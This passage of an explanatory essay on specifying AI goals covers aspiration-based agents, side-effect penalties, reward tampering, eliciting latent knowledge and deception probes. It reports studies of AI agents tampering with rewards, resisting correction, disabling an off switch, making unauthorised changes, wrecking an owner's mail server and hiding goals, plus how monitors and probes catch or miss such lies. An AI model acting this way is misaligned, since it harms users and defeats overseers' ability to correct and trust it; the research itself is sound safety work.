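| Action | Possible averages | Aspiration of 2.5 | Aspiration of 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
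| Take public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 | 2 to 3 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an action can't give an average of 2.5, the robot uses the closest average that the action can give. If the target is an interval, the robot shifts the whole interval until it fits and shrinks it if necessary.

Suppose the robot prefers to walk and its aspiration is 2.5. Walking brings at least 3 apples, so the robot must sometimes take an action that brings fewer. It walks with probability 5/6 and stays at home with probability 1/6, which gives an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. If the aspiration is the interval from 2 to 3, it can walk with any probability between 2/3 and 3/4. The more general version of the method uses 3/4, because it makes the preferred action as likely as possible.

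The robot can also meet an aspiration of 2.5 by taking public transport. Before it leaves, 2.5 is a quarter of the way from the lowest possible average, 2, to the highest, 4. If it reaches the market, where its range is 3 to 6, it again aims a quarter of the way along, at 3.75. It does this by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. If it fails to reach the market, it can only aim for 0. The average over both cases is 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5.

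The robot carries an interval over to the next step in a similar way. If it took public transport with an aspiration of 2 to 3, the midpoint 2.5 becomes 3.75 at the market. The interval keeps its width, so the robot now aims for an average between 3.25 and 4.25. If that interval extended beyond what the robot could achieve, the robot would shrink it.

### What the guarantee covers

The essay proves that this procedure meets the aspiration on average if the aspiration is possible at the start and the robot's model of the world is correct. The proof works backwards from the last step. If the robot will meet its aspiration from every possible next state, the rescaling ensures that it also meets the aspiration for its current action.

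A guarantee about averages doesn't prevent extremes, however. A system that has to restore the average pre-industrial temperature could toss a coin between causing an ice age and runaway warming, which is the essay's example of why the robot should prefer intermediate actions. The shopping robot's average of 2.5 apples is likewise a number it never brings home on any single trip. That hardly matters to a household that shops every week, but it matters a great deal for anything that happens only once.

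Designers can reduce this problem by constraining more than the average. The essay suggests that the household could also require a standard deviation of at most 3 apples and a 95 per cent chance of having at least 10. It also suggests requiring a 95 per cent chance that at least 8 billion people survive, which would still allow a 5 per cent chance that fewer do.

Heitzig also proposes preventing endless recounting by asking for a probability of success clearly below 100 per cent. If the instructions specify 95 to 99 per cent, a system that recounts until it is 99.99 per cent sure violates them. Oddly, this means that a system whose task is too easy must sometimes fail on purpose.

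*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. Its example is an instruction to buy ten oranges or apples in any combination, for at most €1 each. The agent finds reference policies whose average results surround an acceptable point, and mixes them to reach that point. It needs d + 1 such policies for d quantities, and never combines the quantities into a single score.

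In numerical tests on small random environments, the number of policies the algorithm had to try grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. If the policies' results lay in random directions around the chosen point, the algorithm would have to try an average of 2d + 1 policies for d quantities, or seven for three quantities. These tests concern the computation needed to find a policy. The paper reports no tests comparing the harm done by such agents with the harm done by maximisers.

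### Choosing among acceptable actions

Usually only a few policies maximise an objective, but many can meet an aspiration. Heitzig and his collaborators want agents to use this freedom to choose safer actions. Dima and colleagues discuss several criteria, such as how much the result varies and how far the agent departs from a default policy learned from people.

They also propose measuring the "disordering potential" of a state, meaning how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there if it malfunctioned or tried to. Suppose a robot can choose between two routes at each of the next three steps, and every combination leads to a different future. There are eight possible futures, so the disordering potential is log 8, or about 2.1. If the robot is in a locked garage with only one possible future, the disordering potential is log 1 = 0. An agent that prefers low values avoids states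 that would give it a lot of power.

Minimising such a criterion would again be optimisation, so Dima and colleagues suggest giving each acceptable action a penalty g and choosing it with a probability proportional to e^(−βg), where β works like the optimisation pressure in the model of Marklund and colleagues. With three actions whose penalties are 1, 2 and 3, the agent chooses the first about 67 per cent of the time if β = 1 and more than 99.99 per cent of the time if β = 10, so the designer still has to decide how much pressure is safe.

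Choosing completely at random would avoid the difficulty, and Dima and colleagues consider it a useful safety measure in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. But Heitzig has acknowledged that harmful ways of meeting a goal might not be rare enough for this to work. Random choice is reasonably safe if one acceptable plan in a million is dangerous, but if one in three is, the agent needs safety criteria, and it may then exploit their flaws. For example, an agent that strongly preferred predictable results might lock people out, as the greenhouse controller could.

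Turner has argued that the tendency to seek power affects every scheme based on expected utility, including satisficing. Heitzig replies that Turner seems to assume the agent chooses at random from some set of policies, whereas his own agents would choose by criteria that disfavour power. His reply works only if those criteria measure power well.

### The need for a correct model

The guarantee fails if the agent's model is wrong. If public transport gets the robot to the market only half the time, the robot brings home an average of 1.875 apples instead of 2.5. The theory also assumes that the agent can see the whole state, that there are finitely many states and that none recurs. Including the time in the state prevents recurrence, but nobody has a complete list of a city's states.

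Dima and colleagues suggest learning the reference policies by trial and error where no exact model exists, and report preliminary results that make this look feasible for a single quantity. SatisfIA's researchers also want to write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the parts that learn, since training could otherwise turn the system into a maximiser. This excludes systems that consist of one large neural network, such as many language models. Among trained models, the decision transformer is a closer match. It learns from recorded behaviour to choose actions that lead to a requested score, so it doesn't have to aim for the highest one.

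### Competition with maximisers

A trading firm whose program is limited to what the top 1% of human traders do may lose to a rival whose program finds strategies no human uses. Shah's point about economic efficiency also applies here, because developers have a reason to choose whatever performs best on the measures their customers look at.

Heitzig answers that a non-maximising agent need not be weak, because the policy that maximises an imperfect proxy is usually not the best one by people's actual standards. This argument is good for persuading a buyer who eventually notices the difference, but it is less persuasive if the harm falls on others or comes after the sale. Heitzig's list of future work includes studying whether non-maximisers could cooperate to punish maximisers and how mixed populations of the two would develop.

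Some critics think it is a mistake to focus on maximisation. One argued that a competent agent whose goals conflict with ours is dangerous whether or not it maximises, and that a world with 10 per cent paperclips and 90 per cent other things we don't care about is no better than one full of paperclips. Heitzig replied that people might survive if an agent turned only a tenth of the world into paperclips. He thinks that giving up maximisation is necessary but not sufficient for safety, and that some conflict of goals is unavoidable because people disagree with each other.

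### Agents that build maximisers

Armstrong's argument is weaker when an aspiration has an upper limit. A household robot that should bring home 26 apples on average would miss its target if it became a maximiser and bought 500. Dima and colleagues add that even an agent that starts with only a lower limit, as a satisficer does, can acquire an upper limit as it passes its aspiration from one step to the next. It then avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

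But an agent that doesn't maximise can still use a maximiser as a tool. It could build a machine to collect resources and leave it running after meeting its own target. An upper limit on apples wouldn't prevent this if the machine collected something else. SatisfIA's researchers recognise that an agent might get others to maximise for it and may need a further rule against this, but they regard such a rule as beyond the project's present scope.

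The danger from a quantiliser depends on its base distribution. If people in the agent's position build a dangerous maximiser one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. This bound would give little protection if the agent imitates AI engineers, because they routinely train systems to maximise a reward.

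## How can a desired state be described?

It is easy to write down a limit on the number of apples or paperclips, but harder to describe a tidy kitchen. An agent needs a description of the desired state whether it maximises its objective or stops once the result is good enough.

### Sets of possible worlds

If 300 statements describe a kitchen, and each can be true or false, such as "this cup is clean," the kitchen has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No robot could list them all, and a real kitchen would take far more than 300 statements to describe. The robot is also part of the world, so it can't hold a complete description of the world inside itself.

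A goal doesn't have to describe the world completely. "The floor is dry" picks out the half of the states in which that one fact is true, and a robot can understand it without modelling any of those states in full. A robot only needs to understand "odd", "promethium" and "near" to understand the goal of having an odd number of promethium atoms near the centre of the galaxy, although that goal would be very hard to achieve. *An Ontological Model of User Preferences* (2023) argues that human preferences also rank descriptions of situations rather than the situations themselves. For example, someone can prefer tea to coffee without having a particular cup in mind.

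The difficulty then moves to the criterion. In *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), a value v comes with a list of properties, Φ, and the degree of preference between two states s and s′ depends on how likely each is to have them:

preference(s, s′) = f(P(s has Φ), P(s′ has Φ))

For tidiness, Φ might contain "no dirty dishes" and "surfaces wiped". The formula does not determine which conditions belong in Φ, and a robot could meet the first of these by throwing the dishes away. Adding "the household still has its dishes" rules this out, but there are other unwanted ways to satisfy the list.

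*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that no mathematically defined utility function can capture an organism's values, which are mostly implicit. Organisms judge situations using many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. This is a strong argument against writing a formula for everything people care about, but a weaker one against defining when a particular kitchen is tidy, or having a system learn a criterion from examples, since people can recognise a tidy kitchen without being able to define it.

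### When the agent's physics changes

A criterion refers to things in the agent's model of the world, and the agent may replace that model. Suppose an agent has to make diamonds, and its first model says that matter consists of indivisible atoms and that diamond is carbon atoms that each bond to four others. The agent then learns that atoms have parts. Nearly all carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but about one in a hundred has seven neutrons. Chemists count both as carbon, but the original goal mentioned neither protons nor neutrons. If the agent defined carbon as "six protons and six neutrons", the definition would match nearly all the carbon it had seen but exclude the rest. If its next theory describes fields instead of particles, the agent may find no obvious counterpart to "atom".

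In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the collection of states and things in an agent's model. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defines temperature by the movement of atoms, and then adopts quantum physics.

De Blanc proposes translating the new states into old ones. Let U be the utility function on the old states, and let φ(o | s) be the probability that new state s corresponds to old state o. The new utility is

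U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o)

To find φ, De Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, and chooses the pair that lets each model reproduce the other as closely as possible. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there and translating the prediction back should give roughly the new model's own prediction. In matrix form, ψT₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action, where T₀ and T₁ hold the old and new transition probabilities. The same must hold in reverse, and the two models' predictions of the agent's sensor readings should also match. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and minimises the sum.

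In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1, and all other squares have 0.

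The sensors make this goal easy to translate. If the goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5, even though nobody had decided that the middle was half as good. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and is infeasible to compute for large ones.

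### Concepts that the machine may lack

People's values also refer to things in their own models of the world, which may differ from the machine's. Someone may treasure a wooden spoon because it belonged to their grandmother. A robot whose model records only shape, material and position would treat an identical spoon as just as good. Someone else may want the spirits of the house to be content, but an accurate model may contain no such spirits. The closest thing in the model might be the person's peace of mind, which the robot could achieve by persuading them that the spirits don't exist.

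Such gaps may arise because goals shape concepts. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of someone who only wants to reach a park and can therefore treat all routes there as the same. If they also want coffee, they have to distinguish the routes that pass their favourite café from those that don't. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) formalises this idea. A goal ranks probability distributions over experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions, and all distributions it ranks equally form one state. The state description thus follows from the goal, whereas designers usually choose the description first.

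They applied this to rats that chose between two wells of sugar water. The goals that best fitted the rats' choices gave significantly more weight to large amounts and short delays than goals fitted to random choices. This is evidence that researchers can infer a goal from behaviour if they have already chosen a suitable set of possible goals, but it doesn't show that rats form concepts in this way. The theory also gives a designer little help with the spoon, because the designer has to know that the family values the spoon's history before deriving a state description that includes it.

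Some concepts are certain to carry over from one agent to another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about two sets of observations but explain them by different hidden quantities, each of which has to account for everything the two sets have in common. They prove that the first agent's quantity is guaranteed to be a function of the second's if and only if one can also work out the first agent's quantity from either set alone. The condition is necessary because the second agent might use one of the sets itself as its hidden quantity.

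The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both requirements. It can be measured from either half of the tank, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about one half from the details of the other. De Blanc's temperature goal should therefore carry over to a new physics that makes the same predictions about the two halves and explains what they share. An owner's permission to borrow a drill is different, because nobody can discover it by examining the drill. Such a concept may still translate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find a concept inside a neural network.

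There is encouraging evidence that neural networks represent ordinary concepts. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found that, of two early language models, BERT had a category for dates, ELMo had one for people, and both separated small numbers from large ones. Wentworth and Lorell cite later work in which different neural networks largely converged on common internal representations. A designer can now tell a language model to keep a room "tidy" without defining the word, which de Blanc's agent could not have handled. However, a model may understand a word and still do something the user didn't want.

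### Everything the goal leaves out

If 300 facts describe a kitchen, the goal "the floor is dry" specifies one and leaves 299 open. Early AI researchers faced a similar difficulty, called the frame problem, because a description of an action had to state what stays the same as well as what changes. Omitted facts matter because an agent that maximises a proxy may sacrifice whatever the proxy leaves out, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for their model.

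Some researchers therefore penalise an agent for its side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a total reward of the form

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Because this is a penalty and not a ban, a robot can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is large enough. It will walk around a vase if the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

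One simple choice of d measures whether the agent can still reach the baseline state. But a broken vase already makes that impossible, so breaking a hundred costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all N states x:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, for an environment without randomness, it is 1 if the agent can reach x at all and 0 if it can't.

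Suppose a room has three vases, which a robot can break but not mend. The room has eight possible states, and the robot can reach all of them while the vases are intact. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would add 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the other 99 would together add slightly less than that. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, which again requires information about what people value.

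Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected return on auxiliary goal i after action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and a robot that does nothing could get a return of 10 on each. If walking through a vase lowers the first return to 4 and leaves the second at 10, the penalty is λ × 6/20 = 0.3λ.

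Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary goals at random, and in small grid environments five goals were enough to discourage side effects. Their explanation is that different goals often depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue some of them probably also stays able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In a test, an agent that used relative reachability disabled its off switch, while one that planned ahead with attainable utility preservation left it alone. A simpler version that learned without a model of the environment also disabled the switch, because it compared results only one step ahead. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder changes that people want.

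### Three baselines on one conveyor belt

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested baselines with two conveyor belts, one carrying a vase and the other a dish of sushi. In an example that combines the two, a single belt carries both the vase and the sushi, which is on its way to a hungry customer. A robot earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot does nothing, the vase breaks and the customer eats the sushi within the first minute.

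Suppose the robot runs for ten minutes. At the end of each minute, it loses 1 point for each object whose condition differs from the baseline. If it rescues the vase and then puts it back, the vase is intact at the end of the first two minutes and broken at the end of the other eight. All three plans in the table earn the reward for the rescue, so the penalties determine which plan scores highest.

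| Baseline | Rescue the vase | Rescue the vase and take the sushi | Rescue the vase, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Inaction | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Stepwise inaction | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the vase should be intact and the sushi uneaten, so the robot takes the customer's food. The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted. In that world the vase is broken, so the robot collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then lets it break. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and counts the difference once. With this baseline, the robot rescues the vase and leaves everything else alone, as the restaurant owner would presumably want.

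In the experiments, relative reachability produced the same three behaviours, although the inaction baseline caused no problems in a version that penalised only irreversible losses. The stepwise baseline needs a further refinement to include later effects in the comparison, because a vase is still intact when a robot puts it on the belt. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car and ruin the coffee in it anyway, so the robot is not penalised for spilling the coffee.

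### What language models change without permission

Language models have learned a lot about what people normally want left alone, but agents built on them still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, it specified which changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

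The models achieved the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs, but 12.8 per cent of these successful runs included an unauthorised change. Ambiguous requests caused most of these changes. In one such request, the user wanted to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails had that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of runs with ambiguous requests. When the request was clear, only 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

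GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal about equally often, but GPT-5.4 caused collateral damage in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent. Newer models may do better. The test measures whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did. People must also specify the permitted changes for every kind of task.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a more drastic case. An agent was trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password, but instead it destroyed its own mail server, which its owner also needed. The paper compares this to the frame problem, because the agent did not consider how its action would affect the rest of the system.

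### Preferences in the present state

A room is usually in its present condition partly because people have kept it that way. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use that condition as evidence of what people want. For example, if a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, its owner has probably been walking around it to avoid breaking it.

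Their algorithm considers the possible pasts that could have led to the present state s₀. For any candidate set of preferences θ, it calculates

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

and then looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely, taking into account a prior belief about θ. It assumes that people usually choose actions that serve their preferences but sometimes make mistakes. The robot adds the inferred reward to the reward for its task, with a weight that the designer sets.

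Suppose an owner who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of their trips across the room, and an owner who did care never would. After ten trips, the vase would certainly be intact if the owner cared, but would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being intact if they didn't. If the robot initially considered both kinds of owner equally likely and then finds the vase intact, it can be 99.9 per cent sure that the owner cares. But if the vase stands in a corner that nobody passes, it would be intact either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether the owner cares.

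Shah and colleagues compared their method with a penalty for any change to the recorded features of the room and with relative reachability.

| Test | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the route | Avoided it | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Broke it to stop it moving | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Harvest apples without an instruction | Did not harvest | Did not harvest | Harvested |
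| Keep a train powered without an instruction | Let it stop | Let it stop | Replaced the battery |
| Avoid a vase that the owner never passed | Avoided it | Avoided it | Broke it |

Both penalties treated using up a battery as a side effect. The inference method inferred that the owner wanted the train to run, because one of the two batteries was gone and the train was still running. It also inferred that the owner disliked batteries, since it could barely distinguish the two preferences.

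The method broke the vase in the last test because the researchers had given it the owner's starting position, and no sensible route from there passed the vase. When they withheld the starting position, its calculation included routes that did pass the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase. The results also depended on how long the owner was assumed to have been active. Two apples in a basket after a few minutes suggest that the owner wants apples, but two after a whole day suggest that the owner hardly cares about them.

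These were small grid environments, and the researchers gave the algorithm a correct model of how each worked and a list of the features that might matter. Supplying this list avoids much of the difficulty of describing a state, because the method can learn that people value intact vases only if "broken vase" is already on the list. Shah and colleagues also point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so the method wouldn't infer this preference. A robot might also conclude that an owner didn't mind a roof that had leaked for ten years, if it overlooked that the owner couldn't afford to mend it.

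Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to interfere with changes in the environment because it treats the starting state as a guide. The robot let the toy train keep moving, which is some evidence against this. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred reward will usually favour keeping things as they are, so it can conflict with a task that requires change.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the idea to simulated robots. It trained a neural network to work backwards from the observed state, and achieved fairly good performance from a few states. But those states came from an agent already trained on the right reward, and the paper concludes that information from states cannot completely replace supervision of the reward.

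Current language model agents don't always give the existing state enough weight. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user falsely accused agents of making a mistake in correct work. In some tasks, the agent couldn't access the facts that would have refuted the accusation, so the safe response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Agents often "corrected" it instead. They did so more often with work they had just finished than with work backed by saved evidence, even though they had checked the new work themselves.

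## How can a system tell whether the desired state holds?

A greenhouse controller can have a clear definition of moist soil and still lack the measurements to determine whether the soil is moist. Its probe measures only the soil around the tip. If the controller also operates a misting nozzle beside the probe, it can hold the reading at 35 per cent with a cup of water a day while the rest of the bed dries out. This satisfies an objective scored on the probe's readings, but not the grower's goal of keeping soil moisture always between 30 and 40 per cent.

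Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe this gap formally. People's preferences concern states of the world, while an agent has only the history of its actions and observations. To compare the two, they give each history the average value of the states that could lie behind it:

U(history) = E[u(states) | history]

Suppose moist soil is worth 1 and dry soil 0. After ordinary watering, the soil might be moist in 98 of 100 cases when the probe reads 35 per cent, so this history is worth 0.98. If the controller has instead misted the probe for an hour, the soil might be moist in only 10 of 100 cases with the same reading, so that history is worth 0.10. An objective that scores only the latest reading gives both histories the same value. The formula can give them different values because each history includes the controller's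 actions, but it uses the environment's true probabilities, which designers don't know.

### Tampering with the probe, the program or the grower

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separately analyses several places where an agent can interfere with its reward. Misting the probe tampers with the input to the reward function, because the reading no longer relates to the soil as intended. In the paper's example of this, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

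The controller could instead tamper with the reward function by editing the program that turns readings into a score. If the grower sometimes corrects that program, the controller could also block or forge a correction, or influence what the grower says. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and count it as a form of reward function tampering, because the feedback determines what the function becomes.

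A system can earn an undeserved reward without tampering. For example, a controller might water heavily before picking to make the tomatoes heavier. This exploits a badly chosen objective but doesn't interfere with the scales, the program or the grower. Whether something counts as tampering also depends on what the designer intended. A robot changes what its camera shows when it turns its head, but nobody would call that tampering.

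Everitt and colleagues show the incentive on a small grid, where an agent should push diamonds into a goal area and leave rocks out. At first, the program mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. Visiting a user corrects this, but the agent can also change what the program rewards by standing on special squares. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive makes the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

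### Judging the future by the present objective

One remedy is to have the agent predict the states each plan would lead to and score them with its current reward function. Suppose the controller earns 1 point for each hour the soil is moist, but could edit its program to award 1,000 points an hour regardless. An agent that maximises future points would make the edit. An agent that scores plans with its current function would predict that, after the edit, it would have no reason to water and the soil would be dry. Over ten hours, that plan scores 0 and keeping the soil moist scores 10, so the agent does not make the edit.

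The same reasoning can make the agent resist legitimate corrections. On the grid, an agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its present function would govern all its future actions, even if its program is changed. It gains nothing by avoiding the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. But it also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents.

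Both designs depend on assumptions that can fail. If other people can read the reward function, an agent may change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. If the function rewards its own future settings as well as states of the world, the agent also has a reason to alter those settings.

This remedy does not protect the probe either, because a plan to mist the probe still scores well if the present function takes readings as its input. An alternative is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about the state. A controller that knows it misted the probe should believe that the bed is dry, and would then earn nothing for the reading.

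For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that are both 90 per cent confident in the same state, but one stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. The agent's observations must also reveal the true state at least sometimes. If the controller only ever receives readings from the probe, training it to predict them does not require it to represent the rest of the bed.

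A reward based on the whole history can prevent this tampering by prescribing the agent's actions. On a second grid, where the agent can cover its camera with fake diamonds, the designer could reward it only for taking one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. But a designer who could write this reward would already know the solution and have little need for the agent to find it.

### The diamond in the vault

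In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could find out what a system knows when they can't interpret its beliefs directly. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

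Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. To predict the resulting footage, the predictor must in some sense take the theft and the picture into account. These facts are its latent knowledge, which influences its prediction but doesn't appear on screen. Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are sensible but not enough, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They also object that people would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

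One approach is to add a second output to the system's network, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in cases they can't follow.

Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training: a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the footage. If people label 1,000 simple cases correctly, both score 1,000, so the training score gives no reason to prefer either. If they mislabel 10 cases, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990. When the footage fools people, only the direct translator reports the theft. The direct translator also has to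 translate between the predictor's concepts and people's, which may differ.

One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers two worlds that produce identical footage, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator, which reports what a human would conclude from the footage, must give the same answer in both, so designers could reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. But a reporter's answers might also vary with an irrelevant hidden detail, and designers would still need a way to tell such a reporter from an honest one.

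In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that no training strategy that gives feedback only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. They give the example of a weather-reporting AI whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". A capable agent will learn to infer the wind from its other measurements if another station checks its answers, but if the answers are checked only against the jammed gauge, reporting "no wind" will still get the highest score.

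The theorem rules out certainty of success, but success is still possible. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a human simulator, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes another approach, in which developers train a model on judgements from overseers of varying quality and tell it the quality each time. They then ask it to act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This relies on the model extending the pattern to an evaluator better than any overseer in its training.

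### Telling real diamonds from fake ones

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of text examples for testing, including short programs in which a "vault" is a list that initially contains a diamond. Other lines of code may remove the diamond or interfere with the three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness and the vault's description of its contents. In one program, a robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and someone has rewritten the other two checks to give the expected results, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

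The detector learns from 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which contain an undetected theft. Its training data include the measurements but not whether the diamond is really there. Its score is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real diamond above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

One method uses failed tampering, which leaves measurements that disagree. If the hardness reading is right but the shine reading is wrong, something has probably gone wrong in the vault. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise such disagreements, then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree.

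This and three other methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. On stories about an AI that might deceive its auditors, the same method did best, but it fell far short of an almost perfect detector trained on the true answers. Some baselines tended to rank deception above real success. On programs that passed their tests but were wrong, no method closed much of the gap. The researchers wrote or generated all the discrepancies themselves, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a detector would work against an AI that had learned to tamper.

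*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) checks whether a model's behaviour can be traced to trusted data. It achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 in detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that change a language model's behaviour. This result is encouraging for a related problem, but it doesn't show whether the method can detect tampered measurements.

### Reading a model's internals

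By late 2026, probes could sometimes distinguish two models that gave exactly the same answer. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Researchers had trained only one to have it, so only that model was lying. With the reasoning removed and the transcripts otherwise identical, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At one setting, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

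The researchers trained the probe mainly on 163,016 conversations whose text showed whether a statement was false, but it also worked where the text didn't show this. Christiano and colleagues hoped a reporter for the vault would generalize from easy to hard cases in the same way. On agents with a secret second task, the best probe slightly outperformed the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.977.

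The probe is meant to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues infer belief from clear evidence in the conversation, from what the model asserts when nobody pressures it, or from something it must have learned in training. The probe would not catch a controller that mistakenly believed the bed was moist, or one that misled the grower with true statements. Most of the training conversations were also artificial.

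A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If a monitor that performed as the probe did at the 2 per cent setting checked 10,000 reports, 100 of them false, it would catch about 57 of the false reports and also flag 198 honest ones.

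Probes can also learn the wrong signal. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.99 on its own dataset, but the scores already exceeded 0.98 in the first fifth of each model's layers. The probes may therefore have been detecting the instructions given to the model instead of deception.

Simple questioning can reveal what a model knows more effectively than examining its internals. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting it continue revealed the secrets best in every setting. But the researchers knew what each model was hiding, whereas the vault's owner doesn't know what there is to find.

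### When a learned judge decides

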